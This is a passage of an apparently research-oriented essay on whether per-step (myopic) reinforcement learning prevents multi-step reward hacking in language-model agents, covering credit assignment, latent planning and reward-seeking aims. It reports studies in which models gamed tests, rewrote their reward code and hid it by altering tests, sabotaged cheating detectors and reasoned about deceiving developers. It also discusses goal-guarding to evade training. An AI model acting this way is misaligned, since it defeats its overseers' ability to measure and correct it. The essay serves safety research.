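The agent learned to cooperate only when the researchers arranged its starting conditions; otherwise, it always learned to defect. They gave it one invented memory, of defecting after a defection and earning −1/2, and set its fictitious previous action to "cooperate", so that an opening cooperation would earn 0 instead of −1. The cooperation persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, although they have no proof that it would last forever. Context swapping, which moves each learner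 to a different copy of the environment at every step, eliminated the cooperation in all 30 runs. After a swap, a learner inherits another learner's previous action, from which it can learn little about its own.

The experiment doesn't show that the failure is common, since only a third of the runs failed, under conditions chosen to make them fail.

### Selection after a single step

The same correlation explains why population-based training could produce cooperation even when it compared and copied learners after every step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier, and its present reward is higher for that reason. With comparisons at every step, the outer loop never adds up rewards over time, so it can't be selecting cooperation for its later benefits.

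Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that do no learning of their own. All five always cooperate until one switches to defecting. After each step, the outer loop replaces the lowest scorer with a copy of the highest. The first two rows below are their example, and the others follow from the copying rule, with ties broken arbitrarily.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Copying |
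|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 2 replaces 1, no change |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 1, no change |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2 |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | 3 replaces 2, no change |

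Defection spreads to one more agent because it is rewarded in the first step. It then dies out because the defectors bear the consequences of their own earlier actions, and from the sixth step everyone cooperates again.

Cooperation can't invade a population of defectors in the same way, because a lone cooperator among them earns −1 and is eliminated after one step. But the learners in the experiments started with random policies, so a large population included some steady cooperators, and comparing single rewards was enough to favour them. The outcome depends heavily on the initial policies, as it does with Q-learning.

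### Learning rules as decision theories

Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have debated since 1969, has the same structure. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, and recommends taking both boxes because the choice can't change what is in them. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcome one should expect given that one has taken it, and recommends taking only the opaque box because people who do so usually find the $1,000,000.

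*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of Newcomb's problem with smaller payoffs. Taking one box earns 10 if the predictor expected one box and 0 otherwise, while taking both earns 15 or 5 under the same conditions. These are the rewards of the dilemma, multiplied by 10 and increased by 10. Cooperating corresponds to taking one box, and the agent's previous action corresponds to the prediction. If the predictor is right with probability p, one box earns 10p on average and two boxes earn 15 − 10p, so evidential decision theory recommends one box when p is above 3/4 and two boxes when it is below.

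An average of past rewards is an evidential quantity because it reflects the rewards that accompanied an action, whether or not the action caused them. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that a learner facing a series of Newcomb-like problems ends up acting as evidential decision theory recommends if it repeats the actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. In an early test, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard algorithms learned the action with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma.

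Bell and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because their predictor knows the agent's policy but not the particular action it will draw. They study learners that, like Q-learning, assign values to actions, and prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available given that the agent has that policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually almost always takes the action it values most, and that its values become accurate once its policy settles. In Newcomb's problem only taking both boxes is ratifiable, although always taking one box would earn twice as much. (A learner that gives up exploring can also get stuck on one box, since it never finds out what two would earn.)

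This agrees with the arithmetic for a fixed policy, under which defection stays ahead by 1/2. The cooperative Q-learners don't contradict the theorem, because their policies never settled. Bell and colleagues also consider learners whose policies keep changing while their exploration fades out. If the long-run share of each action converges, all the actions with a share above zero must yield the same reward when always taken. Always taking one box yields 10 and always taking two yields 5, so the shares can't converge to a mixture such as 86 to 14. The Q-learners' mixture was possible because they explored at a constant rate.

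The theorems allow for a learner that takes one box in almost every step but keeps briefly relapsing into taking two. Taking two boxes looks better when tried occasionally, at 15 against 10, but worse once it becomes a habit. The theorems' conditions don't determine which of the two outcomes a given learner will reach, and Krueger and colleagues' runs split between them.

Whether a learner cooperates or defects depends on whether its learning rule credits actions or policies, and over what data. Copying whole policies rewards cooperation. A learner that values actions under a settled policy defects, and one that pools data from several policies can cooperate or defect. Bell and colleagues left policy gradients, the usual method for language models, to later work.

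*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer. The agent's decision theory determines what it does if the overseer sees the outcome, but the overseer's decision theory determines it if the overseer sees only the action and has to estimate the outcome. MONA falls in the second category, since its approval is not allowed to depend on observed consequences. An overseer that estimates how things usually go when agents take an action will approve of actions that merely accompany good results. A classifier trained to predict outcomes from past episodes, like the learned overseers in the camera gridworld, does this by default. To avoid this, the overseer has to estimate what difference the action makes, with everything the agent did earlier held fixed.

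### Baselines and value estimates in language-model training

A policy gradient at γ = 0 avoids the trap in the dilemma, even though the agent can't see its previous action. The agent samples each action from its current policy independently of the previous action, so cooperation and defection follow the same mix of previous actions, and the update pushes the policy towards defection. This fits the experiments, in which policy-gradient learners without an outer loop almost always defected. If the policy can see the state, it can learn a separate response to each previous action, and defection is better in every case.

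Most methods for language models do pool rewards from different states or from different versions of the policy, but they use the result as a baseline. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, restate why this is safe. A baseline b that doesn't depend on the action contributes on average

Σₐ π(a | s) · b · ∇ log π(a | s) = b · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. A bad baseline makes training noisier but gives no action an advantage over another.

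Their own method is a good test of the argument because it pools results across changing policies, much as the Q-learner did. It keeps a running success rate for every prompt and discounts old results faster when the policy has changed a lot. A response's credit is its reward minus the prompt's success rate before that response. In the dilemma, this baseline might be badly out of date, but it would lower the credit for cooperating and for defecting by the same amount. *SPO++* (2026) adapts the method to agents that finish their tasks at different times. It fixes the baseline when a task is sent out, so the task's outcome can't affect its own baseline.

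GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, instead compares several responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward. Including the response itself in the mean multiplies its credit by (N − 1)/N in a group of N, without changing which action ranks highest. The comparison becomes less fair when developers apply it to the separate steps of a task. Yao, Fu and colleagues point out in *Back to the Definition* (2026) that agents at the same step number have usually reached different states. In the tests-and-code example, if half the agents in a large group wrote easy tests and all of them then write the best code they can, the mean code reward is 0.75. The agents with easy tests get +0.25 for their code and the others get −0.25, although all the code is equally good for its situation.

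Yao and colleagues call this a systematic bias, and it is one as a measure of code quality. It also looks like a clear case of crediting an action for its predecessor's effects, but the extra credit goes to whatever code the agent writes for those tests, so it cancels on average over the alternatives. Under per-step training, none of it reaches the step in which the agent wrote the tests. The error would justify the worry about exploits only if it differed between actions available in the same state.

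Grouping steps by action could cause that kind of error. *A^2Agent* (2026), on training agents to locate relevant code in a repository, warns against treating turns as comparable just because they share an action. In its training data, about 79 percent of turns involved a different preceding action, and the same action occurred with 3.29 different histories on average. Averaging over all uses of an action would mix these histories, as the Q-learner's averages did, so the method compares only turns with the same recent history.

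In long tasks, many agents now keep only their last few interactions in memory, because the full record would overflow the model's context. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, compared the usual credit estimates with estimates from steps that shared both the current state and the remembered history. They found marked errors in the usual estimates when histories differed, but too few steps matched fully to train on those alone. Their method therefore gives more weight to comparisons with longer shared histories. However, a choice that has dropped out of memory can still affect the present reward, for example through a file the agent changed an hour ago, and grouping steps by remembered history will not detect that effect.

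Methods that estimate a value for each action are more prone to this error than methods that only subtract a baseline. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) trains a value estimator on stored single steps, without the full interaction history, and then makes highly valued actions more probable. If the stored steps came from several policies, and some omitted part of the history affected the reward, an action could get a high value because it often followed histories that raised the reward. The method also counts later reward, so it isn't per-step training, but setting its discount factor to zero wouldn't fix this problem. Pooling data from several policies does no harm when the relevant state is visible. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) proves for a path-finding task that Q-learning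 with a reward for each step reaches the right values even on data from other policies.

Policy gradients lose their protection if developers train on old data as though the current policy had produced it. If such an update uses the two periods from the first table with a single baseline, cooperation receives positive credit. The standard correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. PPO and its relatives include this ratio but limit how much it can change the policy. Large asynchronous training runs, in which slow agents return results from several versions of the model at once, rely on it most.

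Even there, the present reward has to depend on earlier choices that the policy can't see. Most training tasks rule this out because they start afresh for every episode and show the agent what it has done, but training on live users does not rule it out. Bell and colleagues give the example of drivers who cut off self-driving cars because they have learned that such cars are timid. Similarly, users may rate an assistant's answers generously because earlier versions won their trust. A learner that pooled those ratings could credit its current flattery for goodwill that earlier flattery had produced. I know of no experiment that tests for this in a language model.

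## Planning learned in pretraining and habits that spread through shared weights

Even a learning rule that credits every action correctly has to start from some policy, and a language model's policy already has many habits from pretraining. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, much of it by or about people who pursue goals over many steps. For example, a programmer adds a function that is useful only with another one written a week later, or a murderer in a detective novel buys poison before the dinner party. To predict such text well, the model has to infer what these people are trying to achieve. It may therefore already be able to start a plan and continue it when per-step training begins, even if it was never rewarded for doing so.

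### Why next-token training is not short-sighted

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay from 2023, argues that training a model to predict one token at a time mostly doesn't make it myopic. The essay separates three meanings of myopia (not thinking about the future, not valuing accuracy on later predictions, and ignoring the effects of one's own outputs) and argues that only the third describes pretraining.

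A model that predicts the next move in the record of a chess game has to account for the opponent's replies, because the player chose the move with them in mind. Looking ahead therefore improves the next prediction. Pretraining also shapes earlier computation to help predict later tokens. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, computes a list of numbers called a hidden state at each position in the text, and it can use the states from earlier positions to make later predictions. When a later prediction is wrong, training adjusts the earlier computation too. For example, when a text mentions the Eiffel Tower, the model immediately starts to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

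Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, put this into a formula. Let θᵢ be the copy of the weights that the network uses at position i, and ℓⱼ the loss on the prediction at position j. The gradient for the whole text is

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i adjust the computation at each position to improve the prediction made there. Those with j > i adjust it to improve later predictions, much as the return G credits an action with the rewards that follow it. Deleting these later terms makes pretraining short-sighted, as replacing G with the immediate reward does for policy training.

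Ordinary pretraining still gives a model no reason to steer the text, because the text already exists and a prediction can't change what comes next. A commenter on the 2023 essay describes a model in which one component outputs the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and a weaker component has to output the eleventh, 89. The stronger component could help by writing 55.0000000000034, which hides the ninth number, 34, in the decimals. Pretraining never teaches this trick, because the weaker component reads the true text, where the number is just 55. The hidden decimals would be a set-up step, and pretraining gives them no more credit than per-step training would. A pretrained model learns about set-up steps by imitating the people who take them. The essay adds that the model's predictions are no longer fully separate from its training text once that text includes the outputs of language models.

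### Planning within one output

Later positions can use earlier computation without any planning if the features that help with the present token also happen to help later. Wu and colleagues call this explanation "breadcrumbs". In the alternative, "pre-caching", the model computes things it doesn't need yet. To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues compared models trained with and without the terms for later predictions.

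The first experiment used an artificial task that nearly requires pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number and usually has to repeat it, but occasionally it must output a sum of sines computed from the previous ten numbers. A small transformer can do this only if it computes each sine when the number arrives. It learned to do so with ordinary training, even when only one position in a hundred required the sum. Models given short-sighted training did little better than a model that always outputs zero.

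On ordinary text the difference was small. A 124-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with short-sighted training, while a model that couldn't use earlier positions scored 5.33. Short-sighted training kept about 94 percent of the benefit of using the context. But the gap widened with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. The 2023 essay reports the same trend from informal experiments without published figures. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for predictions up to five tokens ahead in Gemma 2, where pre-cached features contributed less than features that were useful immediately.

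These averages could hide planning that occurs only in the few places where a text requires it, such as rhymes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into interpretable features, the researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. The feature for the planned word also affected the words leading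 up to it, including the "like" in "like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems, either because the tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Anthropic later repeated the carrot example on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, then pushed the model's state toward the edited version. This changed the ending about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

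How common such planning is depends partly on what counts as planning. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call it universal in *What's the plan?*. They steered 23 open models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, by changing the hidden state at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it. A line that had ended "where true joy will sing" instead ended "bathed in a golden light". Ma and Rui (2026) reported a more limited result in *Where's the Plan?*. In the largest model of each of three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. But when they swapped in the state from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63 percent of samples. The others, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, still relied on the last word of the first line.

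The two findings are compatible, since Maar and colleagues steered each model wherever steering worked best, which could be at the rhyme word itself. Steering there may change what the model reads more than what it plans. In another test, though, they deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line did lead up to it, although a couplet about birds may tend towards "wing" and "sing" without any planning.

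Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it shows this kind of preparation. Their simplest case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of the Qwen-3 models whose internals they examined, only the largest (14 billion parameters) did this reliably, and features for "accountant" helped produce the "an". In couplets, steering the model could change the rhyme, but the words leading up to it did not make the new rhyme more likely. They conclude that planning several tokens ahead was rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

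Models also tend to plan only a short way ahead in their hidden states when they reason in writing. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its hidden states partway through its reasoning. On a task that asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times, the probes performed at chance, about 50 percent, until the model had counted the last digit, and then their accuracy rose above 90 percent. On easier tasks, the early states contained a rough guess at the answer. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found longer planning horizons in models trained on path-finding, where a wrong first move can ruin the rest of the path.

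### Planning across steps

By Farquhar and colleagues' definition, a couplet is a single step because nothing outside the model responds between the lines. A chain of reasoning is also a single step, however long it is. All this evidence therefore concerns planning within a step, which per-step training doesn't try to prevent.

Planning across steps differs because the plan has to survive a response the agent hasn't yet seen. An agent that writes easy tests to benefit its later program, for example, has to allow for the grader's score or an error message. Hidden states that plan only a few tokens ahead can't do much of this. But a language model can also write its plan down, as coding agents routinely do, and read it at the next step. The limits that Xu and colleagues measured apply to unwritten planning, so they are weak evidence about a model that first writes "keep the tests simple" in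 its reasoning.

Training on reward may itself add to the planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that pretraining is forgiving. If a model fails to foresee "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway and the model carries on from there. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* describes a minimal planning task on which this kind of training fails altogether, because the model learns to lean on the supplied tokens. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which Hanna and Ameisen expect to increase the pressure to plan. Their argument applies to per-step training too, but only as far as the end of the step. A developer who makes the steps longer would presumably get a policy that plans further, and nothing guarantees that its planning stops where the reward does. (One of the models that Xu and colleagues probed had learned its reasoning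 through reinforcement learning, and its unwritten planning was still short.)

Cutting an episode into steps stops later reward from crediting earlier actions, but it doesn't by itself delete the j > i terms that Wu and colleagues removed. When training reinforces a program, it also adjusts what the network computes while reading the tests, provided the tests are still in its context. The update treats those tests as fixed text, so it doesn't reward the agent for writing easy ones. But it does train the network to compute whatever will help with the program when it processes text of that kind. The same weights produce the tests in the next episode, so the agent could end up considering the program while it writes them. Developers could prevent this, though doing so would reduce performance somewhat. No published experiment on per-step training seems to have examined this effect.

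### What per-step training does to inherited planning

Per-step training acts on a set-up step only if the policy takes that step or an alternative during training and the two earn different rewards. It therefore discourages easy tests, which earn 0.1 less than thorough ones, even if the policy already had the habit before this training began. MONA made the gridworld policy unlearn blocking the camera in the same way. If the set-up step and the honest step earn the same reward, the habit remains.

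Developers often protect inherited habits on purpose. To keep a model fluent and prevent it from drifting into strange behaviour, they subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy departs from the starting model. Let π₀ be the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best under per-step reward with this penalty is

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(r(s, a) / β)

Training thus multiplies the odds of easy tests by exp(−0.1/β), and then stops. The result for two starting models is:

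| Strength of the penalty, β | Easy tests, if the starting model writes them half the time | Easy tests, if it writes them 90 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 77% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 55% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 6% |

These percentages are where perfect training would end up, so training for longer wouldn't lower them. At β = 0.1, a policy with a strong initial habit of writing easy tests would still write them in most episodes, even though it earns less reward each time. The penalty preserves good habits just as much. If the starting model nearly always writes thorough tests, a grader that scores short tests slightly higher will do less damage.

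Training also can't penalise behaviour it never samples. Suppose a policy takes a set-up step once in a million episodes. The chance that the step appears in 100,000 training episodes is about one in ten, and a single appearance would barely change the policy. Over 100 million uses after release, the same step would occur about a hundred times. A habit that depends on a particular situation, such as having write access to the log used to monitor the agent, may never come up in training.

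Generalisation offers some protection, because a model that learns to write thorough tests on a few hundred problems will probably write them on others. The model's starting habits may also be harmless. The MONA paper reports that in early versions of the coding environment, the model so rarely tried any exploit that ordinary training and per-step training both produced safe policies. Most people in the pretraining text don't sabotage their own tests, but the text also contains many accounts of people who game targets, teach to the test and mislead inspectors, so a capable model knows these strategies without having to discover them.

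Farquhar and colleagues concede that a model may "pursue reward hacks that are not directly encouraged by its RL training" if its developers have given it a "character". Even a well-meaning character could have this effect. An assistant that wants its users to feel their project is going well has a motive to write tests that the project will pass. Later training on thorough tests might remove that behaviour from coding tasks but leave the motive in place everywhere else.

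### How reinforcing one step changes another

Even without inherited habits, per-step training that rewards completion steps can make set-up steps more likely as a side effect. The same network writes both the tests and the program, so an update that makes a corner-cutting program more likely also changes weights used to write tests.

For a small update, the size of the effect follows from the policy gradient. Let a₁ be the set-up step in state s₁, and a₂ the completion step in state s₂, with credit A₂. Reinforcing a₂ changes the log-probability of a₁ by about

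α · A₂ · ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) · ∇ log π(a₂ | s₂)

The last two factors form a dot product, which is positive when weight changes that favour one action also favour the other. Per-step training makes A₂ depend only on the reward for the completion step, but it doesn't affect the dot product. In a policy that stores every state separately, like a lookup table, the dot product is zero. The value-iteration experiments in the camera gridworld calculated each position's best action directly, so they couldn't show this kind of spread.

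In a language model, the two actions could share something as general as a willingness to satisfy a check without doing the work behind it. A toy model gives an idea of what follows. Suppose the agent writes easy tests with probability p and corner-cutting code with probability q. Each choice depends on one parameter of its own plus one they share. Easy tests cost 0.1, as before. Corner-cutting code scores 0.2 more than careful code after easy tests, perhaps because it is shorter, and 0.2 less after thorough tests. The average push towards easy tests is then

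−0.2 · p(1 − p) + 0.2 · q(1 − q) · (2p − 1)

where the first term comes from the tests' own reward and the second from the code.

| p | q | Push from the tests' own reward | Push from the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.050 | 0 | −0.050 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.018 | +0.040 | +0.022 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.018 | +0.002 | −0.016 |

An agent that starts with a mixture of tests learns to write thorough ones. Training pushes an agent that already writes mostly easy tests further towards them, although they earn less reward and no credit passes from the code to the tests. This push fades once the agent nearly always cuts corners in its code, because it has little left to learn there, and the tests' own reward then moves the agent towards thorough tests. In this model, shared weights therefore delay the removal of a set-up step that lowers reward but don't prevent it. If the set-up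 step doesn't lower reward, its own reward never counteracts the tendency created by training on the code, so that tendency stays.

In Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment, agents trained on per-step reward kept improving on the hidden tests, so there was no sign of harmful habits spreading. But this is weak evidence against such spread, because the agents wrote fairly thorough tests throughout and so had few opportunities to be rewarded for gaming easy ones.

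### Experiments in which rewarded exploits spread

The best evidence that exploits generalise comes from training that did not restrict credit to single steps. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained an Anthropic model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious exploits. The model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, then by flattering a user's writing, then by editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then gave it a copy of the code that calculated its reward, which it had never had access to in training. In 32,768 trials, it rewrote its reward 45 times, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model that had not been trained on the series never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

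The rate was only about one trial in 730, and the model was weak by present standards. But the seven cases matter most here because altering the tests served only to protect another action, a combination that no reward in the earlier tasks had taught. Training the model out of the early exploits reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, partly through invented documents. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training where the cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program with a signal of success before the tests could run. As the model learned to cheat, it behaved worse on evaluations unrelated to passing tests, cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about deceiving its developers.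 When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

Sabotaging a detector is a kind of set-up step, since a weaker detector makes later cheating safer. Training gave the sabotage no immediate or delayed reward. But ending a program early is a single-step exploit, and per-step training would reinforce it as readily as ordinary reinforcement learning does, so cutting off later reward would not have addressed the cause of the sabotage. Per-step training can defend against sabotage that arises this way only indirectly, to the extent that its overseers catch single-step exploits.

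The spread also depended on how the model understood the cheating. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method they call inoculation prompting, it kept cheating but showed far less of the wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses two such prompts, which both say that the training environments may have flaws and list ways to exploit them. One also asks the model to exploit them whenever it can, to help the developers find weak points. According to the paper's title, training the model on synthetic documents doesn't give the same protection. A developer who expects some completion steps to earn reward could describe them as permitted in a prompt, although a policy that treats gaming easy tests as permissible may also be more likely to write such tests.

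In the Anthropic study, ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat-like conversations, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when the model worked as an agent on longer tasks, where set-up steps matter.

### Continuing what an earlier step began

A habit can also spread during an episode, with no change to the weights. At each step, a language model reads what has happened so far and continues it. It learned in pretraining that texts tend to be consistent, and that a character who has begun to deceive someone usually keeps doing so. If a policy takes a set-up step for any reason, that step becomes part of the text it continues.

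That record may make another step of the same kind more likely. If so, the agent might still build on a set-up step later in the episode, even if that step scored low. However, a set-up step can look like ordinary work and set no obvious precedent. In a two-step exploit, the completion step also earns reward anyway, so precedent is hardly needed to explain why the agent takes it.

The tendency to continue an exploit already under way matters more when the exploit has several set-up steps. Suppose an exploit needs five steps, and a policy takes each with a probability of 2 percent, independently. All five then occur in about one episode in 300 million. If the policy takes the first step 2 percent of the time but each later one 40 percent of the time once the previous one is in the record, all five occur in about one episode in 2,000. These rates are invented, but any strong tendency to continue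 would have a similar effect. Per-step training would reduce that tendency only where continuing scored worse than stopping, and only in episodes where the policy had already begun the exploit.

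## Policies that pursue reward and the reach of what they pursue

A policy can take a set-up step out of habit or precedent, without considering what the step will earn. A reward-seeking policy takes the step for the reward, so its behavior changes when it expects different things to be rewarded. Which reward it pursues therefore matters a great deal. In the tests-and-code task, a policy that pursues the episode's total reward gains 0.4 by writing easy tests, so it already has a motive to write them, which per-step training would have to remove.

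### Four aims and the tests they lead to

In *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Alex Mallen argues that the usual reasons to expect reward-seekers apply equally to policies with several similar aims. Seeking reward is a simple goal that works in every training task, but so is seeking to have the present action reinforced, or seeking to be deployed whether or not that brings reward. Mallen calls policies with any of these aims fitness-seekers. A schemer also tries to get deployed, but as a means to some further end. Mallen suspects that training may erode the schemer's reasoning about that end, because the reasoning never affects the reward, and leave a fitness-seeker.

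*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026), to which Mallen contributed, considers policies that seek reward for a wider self, such as every copy of the model in this episode and later ones. The table shows how policies with four of these aims would act in the example. In the last column, the grader now also gives easy tests 0.9, so the policy loses no reward by taking the set-up step.

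| What the policy seeks | Tests it writes during per-step training | Tests it writes once both kinds earn 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the present step | Thorough | Either |
| Total reward for the episode | Easy, until training corrects it | Easy |
| Reward for all copies, over many episodes | Thorough if it is protecting its aim, otherwise easy | Easy |
| Being kept and deployed | Thorough | Whichever it expects the developers to prefer |

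Per-step training is best suited to correcting a policy that seeks the total reward for an episode. Such a policy writes easy tests openly, and training reinforces thorough ones whenever it happens to try them. It has no motive to hide its aim, because its weights change only after the episode, when the only reward it seeks is already settled. A policy that seeks reward over many episodes does have a motive to hide. It can write thorough tests, giving up 0.4 in every training episode, to preserve its aim until nobody is training it. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* calls this goal-guarding. If these arguments hold, per-step training removes aims of intermediate reach but leaves the narrowest and the most far-reaching ones, which produce the same behaviour during training.

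The policy that seeks deployment is the hardest to predict. Writing easy tests during training would weaken the tendencies it seeks to preserve, so it writes thorough ones. Once easy and thorough tests earn the same reward, its choice depends on how the developers will pick the final model. Easy tests help it if the developers compare total reward, but may expose it if they run hidden tests on the programs.

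Even where training corrects the behaviour, it may leave the aim alone. A language model doesn't normally see its rewards. A policy that seeks the total could keep that aim and simply come to believe that thorough tests raise the total, then return to easy tests on learning otherwise. Whether training tends to change an unsuccessful policy's goal or only its strategy is among the open questions listed in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*

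Mallen also expects real aims to be mixed, and a mixture can pass through per-step training unchanged. Suppose a policy counts the present step's reward in full and the next step's reward with a weight w. The weight acts like the discount factor γ, so the policy writes easy tests only if w exceeds 0.2. Training on this task therefore has no effect on any weight below 0.2, because all such policies write thorough tests. If the policy later meets a set-up step that loses only 0.01 of reward for the same gain, it will take that step if w exceeds 0.02. Redwood Research describes a similar problem, in which a small amount of long-term power-seeking could lead a fitness-seeker to undermine future oversight, since the policy may give up very little of what it mainly pursues by doing so. Developers could narrow the range of weights that training leaves unchanged by using tasks whose set-up steps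 lose less reward, but the difference in reward that drives the correction would shrink too.

### What counts as the reward for a step

Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to separate policies that seek the return on their present action from policies that seek the reward for the whole episode. Language models often get a single reward at the end of an episode, and without discounting, every action's return then equals that reward, so the two kinds of policy behave identically. MONA separates them, and Mallen says that it favours the first kind, but adds that it may instead produce a mix of other drives.

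However, seeking whatever reinforces the present action differs slightly from seeking the reward that arrives with it. Both aims lead to the same behavior under per-step training, but not if the policy believes its developers have gone back to ordinary training. Easy tests then count for 1.8 and thorough ones for 1.4, so a policy that seeks reinforcement switches to easy tests without changing its aim, while one that seeks immediate reward behaves as before.

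Mallen treats this as useful because developers could train with approval, then drop the approval for deployment and tell the model so. The model's steps would then work together towards the final result, and it would be as capable as a model that seeks the episode's reward. Mallen hopes it would still be safer, because a single action gives little room to seize power (whether steps that each seek only their own reward could cooperate is a separate question). That may be true of a takeover, but dropping the approval would remove the protection against an exploit made of two ordinary-looking steps.

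Carlsmith's report on scheming distinguishes goals within the training episode from goals beyond it. In the section *Two concepts of an episode*, he sets the boundary at the end of the time span to which the training gradients are directly sensitive. Under per-step training that span is one step, so the total reward for a two-step coding task is a beyond-episode goal, just as a company's profit in ten years would be.

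Carlsmith also discusses a developer who wants long-term profit and gives a model short-term reward for actions that seem likely to produce it. The model might start to pursue the short-term reward. But if the oversight is good enough, the policy that gets the most reward may be one that pursues long-term profit. He still classes that goal as beyond-episode, although training favours it.

MONA's approval works similarly because the overseer rewards each step for its usefulness later. A policy with a goal for how the project turns out would tend to earn high approval. Far-sighted approval can therefore encourage a far-reaching goal that bare per-step reward gives no reason to acquire. The goal may be harmless, or even the one the developer wanted, but a policy that has it is not short-sighted and may take set-up steps the overseer never considered.

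*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* offers tentative judgements of how likely near-future models that seek reward are to have each aim: 55 percent for reward within the episode, 25 percent for reward beyond it with goal-guarding, and 20 percent for reward beyond it without goal-guarding. One argument for the wider aims is that text about AI usually treats a model as one entity with one name, so a model may count all its copies as itself. Training corrects this only when helping other episodes reduces reward in the current one. This can happen when several copies work on the same codebase and each is scored on its own part, but most current training keeps episodes separate.

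Unlike episodes, steps constantly affect each other, so per-step training has far more chances to correct an aim that spans one episode than ordinary training has to correct an aim that spans many. However, hardly any human writing describes someone who cares about a single action and nothing after it, and a model that forms its idea of itself from text is more likely to identify with a whole conversation than with one tool call. The aim that per-step training needs, which is to care only about the current step, may therefore be unnatural to learn.

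### Distant incentives

Someone with a stored record of what a policy did could reinforce that behaviour months later, and a policy that seeks reinforcement might take this into account. Mallen asked whether it would in the title of a February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from May 2026, he warns that people or other AIs could win over a fitness-seeker by offering it what it wants, perhaps even through "remote incentives", without breaking into the developer's systems.

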